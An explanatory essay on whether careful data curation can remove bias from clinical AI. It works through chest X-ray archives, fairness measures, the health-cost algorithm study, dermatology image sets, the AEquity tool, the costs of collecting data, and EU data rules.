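# Can careful data curation remove bias from clinical AI?

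## What do bias and curation mean in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that uses patient data to help clinicians detect a disease, predict its course or decide who needs attention first. Most of it uses machine learning. Developers give a program many past cases, each with a known answer, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The resulting model can then produce an answer for a new patient. Such models analyze X-rays, photographs of skin, laboratory results and doctors' notes. By May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices, as Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues report in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026).

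Many clinical AI models work better for some groups of patients than for others, which researchers usually call bias. One response is to treat bias as a fault in the data and repair it by curation, which means choosing, collecting, balancing, checking, relabelling and documenting the data used to train and test a model. Zhang, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) argue for this approach in *A data-centric perspective to fair machine learning for healthcare*, on the grounds that it is better to keep a model from learning a bias than to correct the model afterwards. Both "bias" and "curation" are less precise terms than they seem, so it helps to follow one imaginary model from the first scan to its use on a ward.

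### One model, from scan to decision

Suppose a hospital wants a model that flags chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), so that a doctor can arrange a heart scan. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, divide such a project into five stages: collecting data, preparing and annotating them, developing the model, evaluating it and deploying it. They identify 29 possible sources of bias across these stages, most of which arise from choices people make.

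The team has to decide whose scans to use, and public archives are the easy option. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes three large American ones: ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) (about 112,000 images), CheXpert from Stanford Hospital (224,000), and MIMIC-CXR from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (377,000). None is a sample of the general public. According to *CheXclusion* (2020), an early comparison of chest X-ray models across patient groups, the NIH hospital treats more complicated cases, the Stanford archive leans towards specialist referrals, and the Boston images come from an emergency department.

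Patients do not count equally within an archive either. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* that the NIH set holds from 1 to 184 images per patient, so a team that trains on every image gives a few very ill people too much weight. A team that leaves out images from portable machines gives sicker patients too little weight, because they tend to be the ones who need those machines.

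Curation also involves choices about measurement. In a standard chest X-ray, the beam enters through the patient's back (the posterior-anterior, or PA, view). For patients who cannot stand, staff often send it through from the front (the anterior-posterior, or AP, view), which makes the heart look larger. The team must decide whether to accept both views and whether to give the model the patient's age and sex.

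Someone must also decide the label, the answer that counts as correct for each case. The cheapest way is to run a text-mining program over radiologists' written reports, which is how ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert got their labels. CheXpert's program marks some findings as "uncertain", so each later user must decide whether to count them as present or absent. Human readers cost more. For VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, three radiologists independently labelled every training image and five agreed on a label for every test image. A heart ultrasound would be an even better reference standard, but only patients whose doctors have already ordered one have a result. Outside imaging, developers often use a proxy label, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for it.

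Teams usually set aside a random part of the same archive for testing. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on 178,684 CheXpert images and tested it on 22,281 others. If a team splits the archive by image instead of by patient, the same person can appear in both parts, and the model will look better than it is. A team can also change the mix of the test set on purpose. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalanced its test set so that differences in how common a disease was would not distort the comparison of groups.

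The finished model gives each X-ray a score, and the hospital needs a threshold above which a score becomes a flag. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept one model's scores unchanged and lowered only the thresholds for rare findings. The average miss rate for those findings fell from 47% to 27%, while the number of rare-finding flags rose from about 5 to 39 per 100 X-rays. The test set held only 56 rare-finding cases, so the miss rates are rough. A person has to look at every flag, which is why Pham and colleagues treat the threshold as a matter of clinical policy. The hospital also decides who sees the flags and what they are expected to do about them.

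### How to measure a model

Suppose the team now tests its model on 1,000 patients from two subgroups (the figures are invented). A subgroup is any set of patients who share a characteristic, such as sex, age, race or skin tone, or a combination of these.

| | All patients | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| With an enlarged heart | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| With an enlarged heart and flagged | 82 | 72 | 10 |
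| Without an enlarged heart | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Without an enlarged heart but flagged | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 90% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Average predicted risk | 9% | 10% | 6% |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. It barely differs between the subgroups, because nine in ten patients have a normal heart and the model classifies most of them correctly. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags; the rest are false negatives. Sensitivity differs widely, with the model finding 72 of 80 enlarged hearts in subgroup A and 10 of 20 in subgroup B. A reader who looked only at accuracy would miss this gap. The false positive rate, the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags,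 is the same for both subgroups.

AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Calibration, which AUC does not measure, is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of a hundred patients, about twenty of them should have an enlarged heart. A proper check compares predicted and actual rates at each level of risk, but the averages in the last row are enough to show a problem. The model predicts an average risk of 6% in subgroup B, where 10% of patients have the condition.

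Prevalence, the share of a group that has the condition, is a property of the patients rather than the model, but it affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In subgroup A, the model flags 144 people, and half of them have an enlarged heart. If only 2% of the subgroup had one, fewer than one in six flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

Real models produce tables like this. The one that Bissoto and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 0.87 but a sensitivity of 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Its results by race were mixed. Accuracy was lower for Black patients than for White patients (0.83 against 0.87). The model detected a larger share of the enlarged hearts in Black patients (a sensitivity of 0.60 against 0.43) but also raised more false alarms (a false positive rate of 11% against 6%). Whether this puts Black patients at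 a disadvantage depends on which error does more harm, and some measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

### Three meanings of bias

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, define AI bias as bias that arises at any stage from data collection to use. This definition is broad enough to cover a dataset that misrepresents people, a model that performs unequally and unequal care. These problems often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

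A dataset can misrepresent a hospital's patients without harming any of them. For example, a hospital's archive might hold four X-rays of men for every one of a woman, although half its patients are women. If an enlarged heart looks the same in both sexes, and the archive still has plenty of women's X-rays, a model trained on it may well detect the condition equally often in women and men who have it.

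Even if the archive matches the hospital's patients exactly and every label is correct, the model can still perform worse for people too ill to stand, because their X-rays are taken in the AP view, which makes a normal heart look large. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, sensitivity was 0.46 on AP images and 0.59 on PA images, even though the AP images outnumbered the others by more than five to one. This weakness doesn't affect those patients' care if a radiologist reads every bedside X-ray within the hour and orders heart scans without consulting the model's flags.

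A model that performs equally well across groups on well-chosen data can also lead to unequal care. Patients whom the model flags need a heart scan, and those without a car will get fewer scans if the scanner is an hour's drive away. Clinicians may also respond differently to the same advice. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulation with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians (*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*). The doctors made diagnoses from photographs, drawn from a set of 364 spread almost evenly across skin tones, and then saw a model's suggestions. The model was about equally accurate on all skin tones. Its suggestions raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third, but the gap between light and dark skin widened among the primary-care physicians, who had started out four percentage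 points less accurate on dark skin. The simulation covered diagnosis, not treatment, but wrong diagnoses are one way care becomes unequal.

Most research concerns unequal performance. Of the 467 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 346 compared measures such as sensitivity between groups. All 467 used retrospective data, which researchers can use to measure how well a model would have classified past patients, but seldom how it changed anyone's treatment.

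### How data can differ between subgroups

The simplest difference between subgroups is size, since an archive may hold few patients from one of them. Subgroups may also differ in how common the disease is, how it looks, the machines that recorded their data, or the rules used to label that data.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort these differences by cause, an approach that Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, had brought to the field. Their starting point is that an image contains two sorts of information. Some features are there because of the disease, such as the width of the heart's outline. Others are there because of who the patient is or where the scan took place. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use this to define an unbiased dataset. Write Y for the label, X_Z for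 the features that the disease causes and X_A for the features that reveal the subgroup. The dataset is unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

In other words, once the signs of disease are known, knowing the subgroup does not help predict the label. The definition does not depend on how many patients are in each subgroup. An archive of 990 men and 10 women can meet it, and a model may still do badly on the women because it had too few examples to learn from. Jones and colleagues would attribute that to the model's training, not to bias in the dataset.

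A dataset can fail the definition in three ways. In a *prevalence disparity*, the characteristic is linked to how common the disease is. Alzheimer's disease, for example, is more common in older people. But a skin clinic's records may also show different cancer rates by race only because some patients cannot get an appointment. In a *presentation disparity*, the same disease appears differently. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. One region may also refer patients for ultrasound later than another, so its scans show more advanced disease. Differences in equipment can cause this disparity too. In an *annotation disparity*, similar patients receive different labels. A program that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports may work better on English reports than on Spanish ones.

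Each pair of examples mixes something worth learning with something that is not. Jones and colleagues call a causal link fair if a model should use it and unfair if it should not. They suggest a rough test, which is to ask whether the link would still exist if the model were used in a setting without bias. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would still exist there, but the missing appointments would not.

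Recorded rates alone cannot establish whether a difference between subgroups is real or the result of missed diagnoses. Suppose an archive records an enlarged heart in 10% of subgroup A and 5% of subgroup B. The condition may be half as common in B, or it may be equally common and doctors missed half of the cases in B. The archive would look the same either way, but the labels would need redoing only in the second case. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) identifies this problem in a well-known study of chest X-ray models. In the CheXpert dataset, the label "no finding" applies to 7% of White women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. With rates that far apart, a single threshold should produce unequal errors even if every label is correct, so unequal errors are weak evidence that doctors underdiagnosed anyone.

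### What curation can change

The options for curating data depend on how patient groups differ. For example, in *An AI-Guided Data Centric Strategy to Detect and Mitigate Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2023) recommend balancing the groups when one is merely under-represented, but collecting data from extra patients in a group where the disease takes more varied forms.

| How the subgroups differ | What curators can do | Who proposes it |
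|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | Balance the groups; use one image per patient | Gulamali and colleagues; Weng and colleagues |
| How common the disease is | Collect more data, or resample the data to match the intended population; leave real differences in place | Jones and colleagues; Bernhardt and colleagues |
| How the disease looks | Collect more patients from the group with the more varied disease | Gulamali and colleagues |
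| How staff measure it | Gather enough images from every type of machine, or restrict the model to one type | Drukker and colleagues |
| How it is labelled | Relabel everyone by the same rule; use several annotators; replace a poor proxy label | Jones and colleagues; Drukker and colleagues; Gulamali and colleagues |

Changing the training procedure, or giving each subgroup its own threshold, is not curation, though developers may do both as well.

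Documentation applies to every row, because only someone who knows how the records were produced can tell a real difference in disease from a missed diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues recommend a datasheet for each dataset that describes how the data were collected, how patients were selected, the intended use and any known biases. For the imaginary model, the datasheet would state whether the hospital left out portable X-rays, which program produced the labels, and how the team handled reports in which the radiologist was unsure.

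## Why might better data and testing be enough?

The optimistic view of clinical AI treats a disparity as an engineering fault. Developers find the part that causes it, replace that part and test the machine again. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns its disparities from data.
2. People can inspect the data, find what is wrong with them and change them.
3. Developers can retrain the model on the changed data and test it again on each subgroup.
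4. Developers can therefore remove the disparity, going round this loop as often as they need to.

The first premise rests on the fact that models learn from past cases. When a model misses more disease in women than in men, those cases are the obvious place to look for the cause. The second and third premises describe ordinary engineering practice. If all three hold, nobody has to invent a special training method or apply different rules to different patients.

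In a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan made the case for this view by comparing two studies he had worked on. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. The researchers spent months on covert work before they had any data, and the average result did not reveal which firms were at fault. Changing hiring managers' habits is harder still. In the second study, of a health-care algorithm, the researchers could in effect query the software hundreds of thousands of times about what it would do with a given patient, then compare the results by race. They and the manufacturer soon had prototypes of a repaired version.

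Mullainathan claims that software is easier to correct than people, though it can still be hard. His claim also depends on "proper regulation", which he said the United States lacked. Under such regulation, developers would have to store the data they use to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine that data.

In 2026, a brief from KFF, an American health-policy research organization, similarly concluded that careful design and inclusive data collection can reduce bias, according to AONL's *Brief discusses promise, pitfalls of AI use in reducing health disparities*. The brief also called for a diverse workforce and transparency, neither of which is a property of a dataset.

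### The health-cost algorithm

The algorithm in Mullainathan's second study helped choose patients for "high-risk care management". These American programs give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

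In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the scores that one such product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients who scored in the top 3% were automatically put forward for the program. For the rest of the top 45%, the health system asked the patient's doctor to consider it.

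Cost was a proxy label for need. Sicker people usually receive more care, and insurers already hold the cost figures, but spending also depends on whether patients manage to get care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations, including transport, job and childcare demands, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

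The researchers exposed the problem by checking the same scores against two outcomes, cost and illness. The scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who tested the model only against cost, its training label, would have found almost nothing wrong. But the scores were poorly calibrated for illness. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

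The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers compared the White patient who had barely qualified with the Black patient who had narrowly missed out, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. It therefore measures how large the bias was, and a repaired model would not necessarily reach 46.5%.

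The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third to see what a working model could achieve. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of everyone's costs | Their share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
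|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, and the selected group accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. A health system that runs the program mainly to save money might prefer the first row, although Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programs work mostly by preventing medical crises, not by lowering every kind of cost.

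The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The patients, the inputs and the training process stayed the same. Adding more Black patients but keeping the old label might only have made the model better at predicting how little the health system spends on them.

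The study also supports Mullainathan's comparison with people. Doctors had a say in who joined the program, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Selection by predicted illness among patients with similar scores would have made it 26.9%, so a better label would have raised the share far more than the doctors' judgment did.

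The audit was simple because the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. Companies usually keep most of this information private. In 2023 Obermeyer told TIME that such problems "are fixable", and that work with some of the companies had undone "a lot of that bias". This is a strong claim about one kind of fault, in which the software predicts the wrong thing and the records already contain a better label.

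### New images of darker skin

Other disparities call for data from new patients. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection of 656 photographs of skin conditions from Stanford's clinics. They chose the images so that they could compare light and dark skin, and biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis.

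The researchers used it to test three existing models that distinguish malignant from benign conditions. AUC was roughly a third lower than in the models' original tests, and all three did worse on dark skin than on light skin. The team then fine-tuned models on the new images, continuing their training with this small, specialized dataset. This closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

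Here new data did close the gap, but the labels mattered too. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were also less accurate on dark skin. If the team had relied on such judgments for labels, as many skin datasets do, adding images of dark skin would have added more wrong labels. The main weakness is scale, because the extra training and the test together used only a few hundred photographs from one institution. The result shows that the gap can close there, but doesn't guarantee that it will at other clinics or with other cameras.

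### AEquity and the choice between more data and new labels

A developer who finds a disparity needs to know which repair to try, preferably before paying for it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a tool for making that choice using learning curves, which plot a model's error against the number of training examples. The error usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. If it levels off later for one group, that group's cases are probably more varied, and a model needs more of them.

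The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For chest X-rays, the researchers used 512 Black and 512 White patients, about 3% of the data.
2. Pass the records that share a label, such as pneumonia, through the model that the developers intend to use, and keep the numerical summary that it produces for each record.
3. Train an autoencoder on those summaries. This is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, so its error reflects how hard the records are to learn without any attempt at diagnosis. Repeat this with samples of different sizes.
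4. Fit a curve to the errors and use its curvature to estimate a sample size. The result, called AEq, is on a logarithmic scale, on which one extra point means twice as many examples.
5. Calculate AEq for each group separately and for the groups together, then compare the values.

If two groups have very different values for the same label, the label may mean something different in each, and developers should look for a label whose values differ less. If the value for the combined data is lower than either group's value, the problem is probably under-representation, and balanced collection should be enough. If the combined value is higher than either group's, developers should collect mainly from the group whose cases are harder to learn.

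Gulamali and colleagues first tried the tool on the health-cost data, where they already knew which label was better. Among high-risk patients, the values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when they defined risk by total cost. When they defined it by chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the better label.

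A second trial, on deaths in a US national health survey, is harder to interpret. AEq for death within five years was 7.0 for White patients, 6.6 for Black patients and 7.0 for both together. With those values, the published rule called for collecting more data from White patients. The researchers prioritized Black patients instead, and reported that the gap in AUC shrank by up to 80%. They had also switched from predicting death within one year to predicting death within five, so the choice of patients explains only part of the improvement.

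In their main result, the researchers reported that the gap in AUC between Black and White patients on chest X-rays fell by 29% to 96.5%. "Collection" in this experiment meant drawing up to 30,000 images from existing archives in the proportions that AEquity recommended. The table shows five of the nine findings. The gaps are percentages, and the researchers calculated them before rounding the AUCs.

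| Finding | AUC before (White, Black) | AUC after (White, Black) | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.76 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.69 | 6.4% | 0.6% | 90.6% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.65, 0.64 | 3.8% | 1.5% | 59.5% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.70 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 49.4% |
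| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.61 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 29.0% |

The 96.5% figure is for enlarged hearts, where there was hardly any gap to close. The atelectasis result is much better evidence for the method, because the model improved markedly for Black patients without getting worse for White patients. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model became worse for White patients. For consolidation, the model became less accurate for both groups.

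The researchers repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a more powerful type of image model. Curation hardly changed its largest gaps. The difference in AUC fell from 0.074 to 0.070 for pneumothorax and from 0.053 to 0.051 for consolidation. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the archive's existing mix of patients, so those gaps did not change. Yet even without guided collection, the transformer's AUC for pneumothorax in Black patients was 0.74, higher than the 0.70 that the weaker model reached after curation. Black patients with a pneumothorax would therefore be better off with the transformer, despite its wider gap.

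Percentage reductions also depend on the choice of measure. For Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, the researchers reported a 14% reduction in bias when measured by sensitivity and a 33% reduction when measured by false negative rate. The two rates always add up to 100%, so when a group's sensitivity rises, its false negative rate falls by the same amount. The reported reductions differ only because the researchers scaled them differently.

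All the X-ray results depend on the assumption that the archives' largely text-mined labels are correct. Gulamali and colleagues did not look for label bias in the X-rays because they had no better labels for comparison. They cite earlier work in which errors in the "no finding" label were about equally common across race and sex, though more common in patients over 80. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one label. If radiologists overlooked pneumonia more often in one group, the same omissions would appear in the training and test sets, and a model that reproduced them would score well. Curation could then eliminate the measured gap between groups without changing the real one.

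The other two successes have stronger evidence behind them. The dermatology team had tissue diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and clinical measurements that were separate from the cost label, although these enter the record only if a patient sees a doctor. If Black patients saw doctors less often than their health required, the records would understate their illness, and the true bias would be larger than the researchers measured.

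### The conditions for success

The short argument needs more premises than it states. The successful repairs depended on at least six, and each of them can fail:

1. People can identify the cause of the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues knew exactly what the algorithm predicted. AEquity can indicate that one group's cases are more varied, but Gulamali and colleagues accept that it cannot establish whether, for example, poor access to care is the reason.
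2. Better data exist, or somebody can obtain them. The hospital already held records of chronic illness, and Stanford already held the photographs and tissue diagnoses. Elsewhere, developers may have to find them. Obermeyer co-founded a company, Dandelion Health, to give developers free access to health data such as mammograms linked to cancer outcomes five years later, as TIME reports.
3. The new data make predictions better for the group that needs help. This held for atelectasis but not for consolidation.
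4. The test uses a measure of the truth that does not share the fault in the training labels.
5. The patients in the test resemble those whom the model will meet. In KFF's *What AI Can Do* (2026), John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, recalls algorithms from a Washington hospital group with mostly insured patients. They failed at a clinic six blocks away, where most patients were on Medicaid. It is an anecdote without figures, but better data from the first site would not obviously have helped at the second.
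6. Somebody runs the tests and acts on the results. Halamka says that every algorithm at Mayo has a "data card", which describes the patients in its training data, and a "model card", which gives its performance by race, age, sex and ZIP code. Few rules compel others to do the same. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, warns that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Seven years after Mullainathan made "proper regulation" a condition of the optimistic argument, the United States still does not meet it.

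## Can the missing data be collected?

The most convincing fixes for bias so far used existing records. Developers who need data on patients missing from the archives available to them must persuade other hospitals to share records or patients to provide new data.

### Where the records are

Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) describes a survey of more than 70 studies that used American patients' data to train diagnostic algorithms. Most of the data came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and the other 47 states contributed little or nothing. The survey is six years old and the balance may have shifted, but two of the three large chest X-ray archives that American researchers rely on still come from Stanford and Boston. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues note in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) that most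 health datasets worldwide come from a few countries, and that samples from big urban hospitals can leave out people in remote places.

*Health Care AI Systems Are Biased*, a Scientific American article by the survey's researchers, explains why hospitals keep data to themselves. Privacy laws impose severe penalties for mistakes in sharing data. Hospitals also compete, and one study found that those that shared data were more likely to lose patients to local rivals. The public distrusts any attempt to pool personal data after watching technology companies use it for two decades. The only ordinary engineering problem among these obstacles is that many record systems cannot exchange files.

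Governments have overcome similar obstacles. Women and minority groups were long under-represented in clinical trials, and correcting this took regulators, researchers, industry and a 1993 act of Congress, though the work is still unfinished. Zhang and colleagues point to a more recent example, All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research program that concentrates on recruiting under-represented groups. A single company or hospital could hardly do the same.

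### How quickly a subgroup shrinks

Even a very large archive can hold few useful cases from a small group. If 4% of patients belong to a subgroup and 5% of that subgroup has the disease, only 0.2% of all patients are cases from the subgroup. A developer who wants to know how well the model works for each sex in four age bands would have to divide those cases among eight groups.

| Step | Records left |
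|---|---|
| Whole archive | 100,000 |
| In the subgroup (4%) | 4,000 |
| With the disease (5%) | 200 |
| Of one sex (half) | 100 |
| In one of four age bands (a quarter) | 25 |
| Set aside for testing (a fifth) | 5 |

Twenty-five cases are far too few to train a separate model, and five are too few to measure sensitivity with any precision. Twenty-five is also an average, so if the disease mostly affects older people, the youngest age band may have only two or three cases.

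To get 200 cases in each of the eight cells, the developer would need 1,600 cases, and therefore 32,000 patients from the subgroup. Collecting records from all patients as they arrive would take 800,000 records, more than the roughly 713,000 images in the three American X-ray archives combined. Recruiting directly from the subgroup would take far fewer, but developers can do this only if they can tell who belongs to it.

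Missing data often can't be collected. According to Alderman and colleagues, many datasets record patients' characteristics poorly, and records from underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete or wrong. If staff left the patient's race blank in a fifth of the imaginary archive's records, about 160 of the 200 cases would remain usable, or 20 per cell. The loss would be greater if staff left it blank more often for this group.

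Merging small groups into a larger category makes the numbers look better, but it can hide a model's poor performance in one of those groups. Suppose a category labelled "Asian" contains 300 people with a disease from one community, in whom a model detects 90% of cases, and 100 from another, in whom it detects 60%. The combined sensitivity is 82.5%, and anyone who sees only that figure won't know that the model misses 40% of cases in the second community. Categories also differ between countries, and in some places caste or tribe matters more to health than race does. Some curators delete the records of patients who don't fit the categories, such as those whose gender was not an option on the form.

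### What collection costs

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) examines these compromises through interviews with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Most of them worked on general collections of images or text, and most were in North America or Europe. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the kinds of difficulties curators face than of how often hospitals face them.

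Several curators had to choose between checking their data carefully and building a large dataset. Small datasets are easier to check, but one curator doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large, and some settled for building test sets instead. Others found that more diversity in one respect meant less in another, because no budget covers every combination of race, place and time of day. Curators who wanted fine-grained categories used coarse ones when data or time ran out. Two objected to the usual male-or-female coding in medical data, but curators often felt obliged to use categories they considered inadequate.

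Labels were expensive too. One curator offered radiology experts $75 to $100 an hour and still struggled to recruit them. If a reader needed one minute per X-ray, labelling one X-ray for each of those 32,000 patients would take about 530 hours and cost $40,000 to $53,000 at these rates. Three independent readers would cost three times as much. A company with a product to sell could afford this if it could recruit the experts. Collecting data in regions with few phones or poor internet access also means paying for equipment and local staff, and somebody must keep paying to maintain the dataset.

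Commercial incentives often discourage companies from collecting the missing data. One curator described clients who saw that a product worked for 99% of their customers and asked, "why do I need to care about that last 1%?" This can be a reasonable question for a business, because a small group may cost more per patient to study than a large one and bring in less revenue.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the details needed to detect a disparity can also identify a patient. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025), in *In the Picture*, call demographic details essential for judging whether a model is fair, but warn that even anonymized records carry a risk of re-identification. The risk is greatest in the smallest groups. For example, a dataset may contain only one woman over 80 from a particular community with a rare lung disease, and a neighbor could recognize her. Alderman and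 colleagues point out that in some countries, a patient could be imprisoned if their sexual orientation were exposed. They suggest that curators publish only group totals where individual details would be dangerous. Totals show the makeup of a dataset, but a developer cannot use them to calculate a model's sensitivity for each group.

Federated learning is one partial solution. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This helps when a group's records are scattered among hospitals, but it can't help if no hospital has any.

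If distrust of the health system is more common in one group, asking for consent will leave fewer of its members in the dataset, but taking their records without asking would give them another reason for distrust. Alderman and colleagues want curators to state what patients were told and whether they consented. Where relevant, curators should also explain how they respected the right of communities, especially Indigenous ones, to control data about their own people.

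### What standards and laws require

These requests are part of STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman and colleagues published after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Eighteen are for people who build datasets and cover where the data came from, which groups are missing and why, how often a characteristic is "unknown" or "other", and which labels are likely to be biased. The other eleven are for developers, who should name the groups at risk in advance, report performance for each of them, and plan for any risk they find.

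The recommendations are voluntary, although a regulator or funder may impose them, and they set no minimum number of patients for any group. A dataset can therefore meet the documentation standard and still contain nobody from a given community, as long as its curators disclose this. Alderman and colleagues intended this, because they believe that no dataset is perfect and want curators to admit weaknesses instead of hiding them. But documentation only helps people who find it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that CheXpert, the Stanford X-ray archive, was first released without a datasheet. Some of its creators later helped to write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it.

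Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding law. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not classed as high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The data behind a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The companies that develop these systems must also look for harmful biases and correct them. The article sets no minimum number of patients for data to count as "sufficiently representative".

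Checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity. European privacy law normally bars organizations from processing "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, widened an existing exception to this ban and postponed the act's main duties.

| | Before the Omnibus | Since 27 July 2026 |
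|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Also organizations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems |
| Start of high-risk duties for listed stand-alone uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of high-risk duties for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Hospitals gain most from the first change, because they can now use this exception to test a purchased model on their own patients. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets strict conditions. The exception applies only if the work cannot be done effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. The organization must replace names with codes, control access, share the data with no other party and record why it needed them. It must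 delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

Two of these conditions cause problems for small groups. Two hospitals with 25 cases each cannot pool them under this exception, so they would need another legal basis, such as the patients' consent. A developer who deletes the data after a repair may have to collect them again to check whether the repair lasted.

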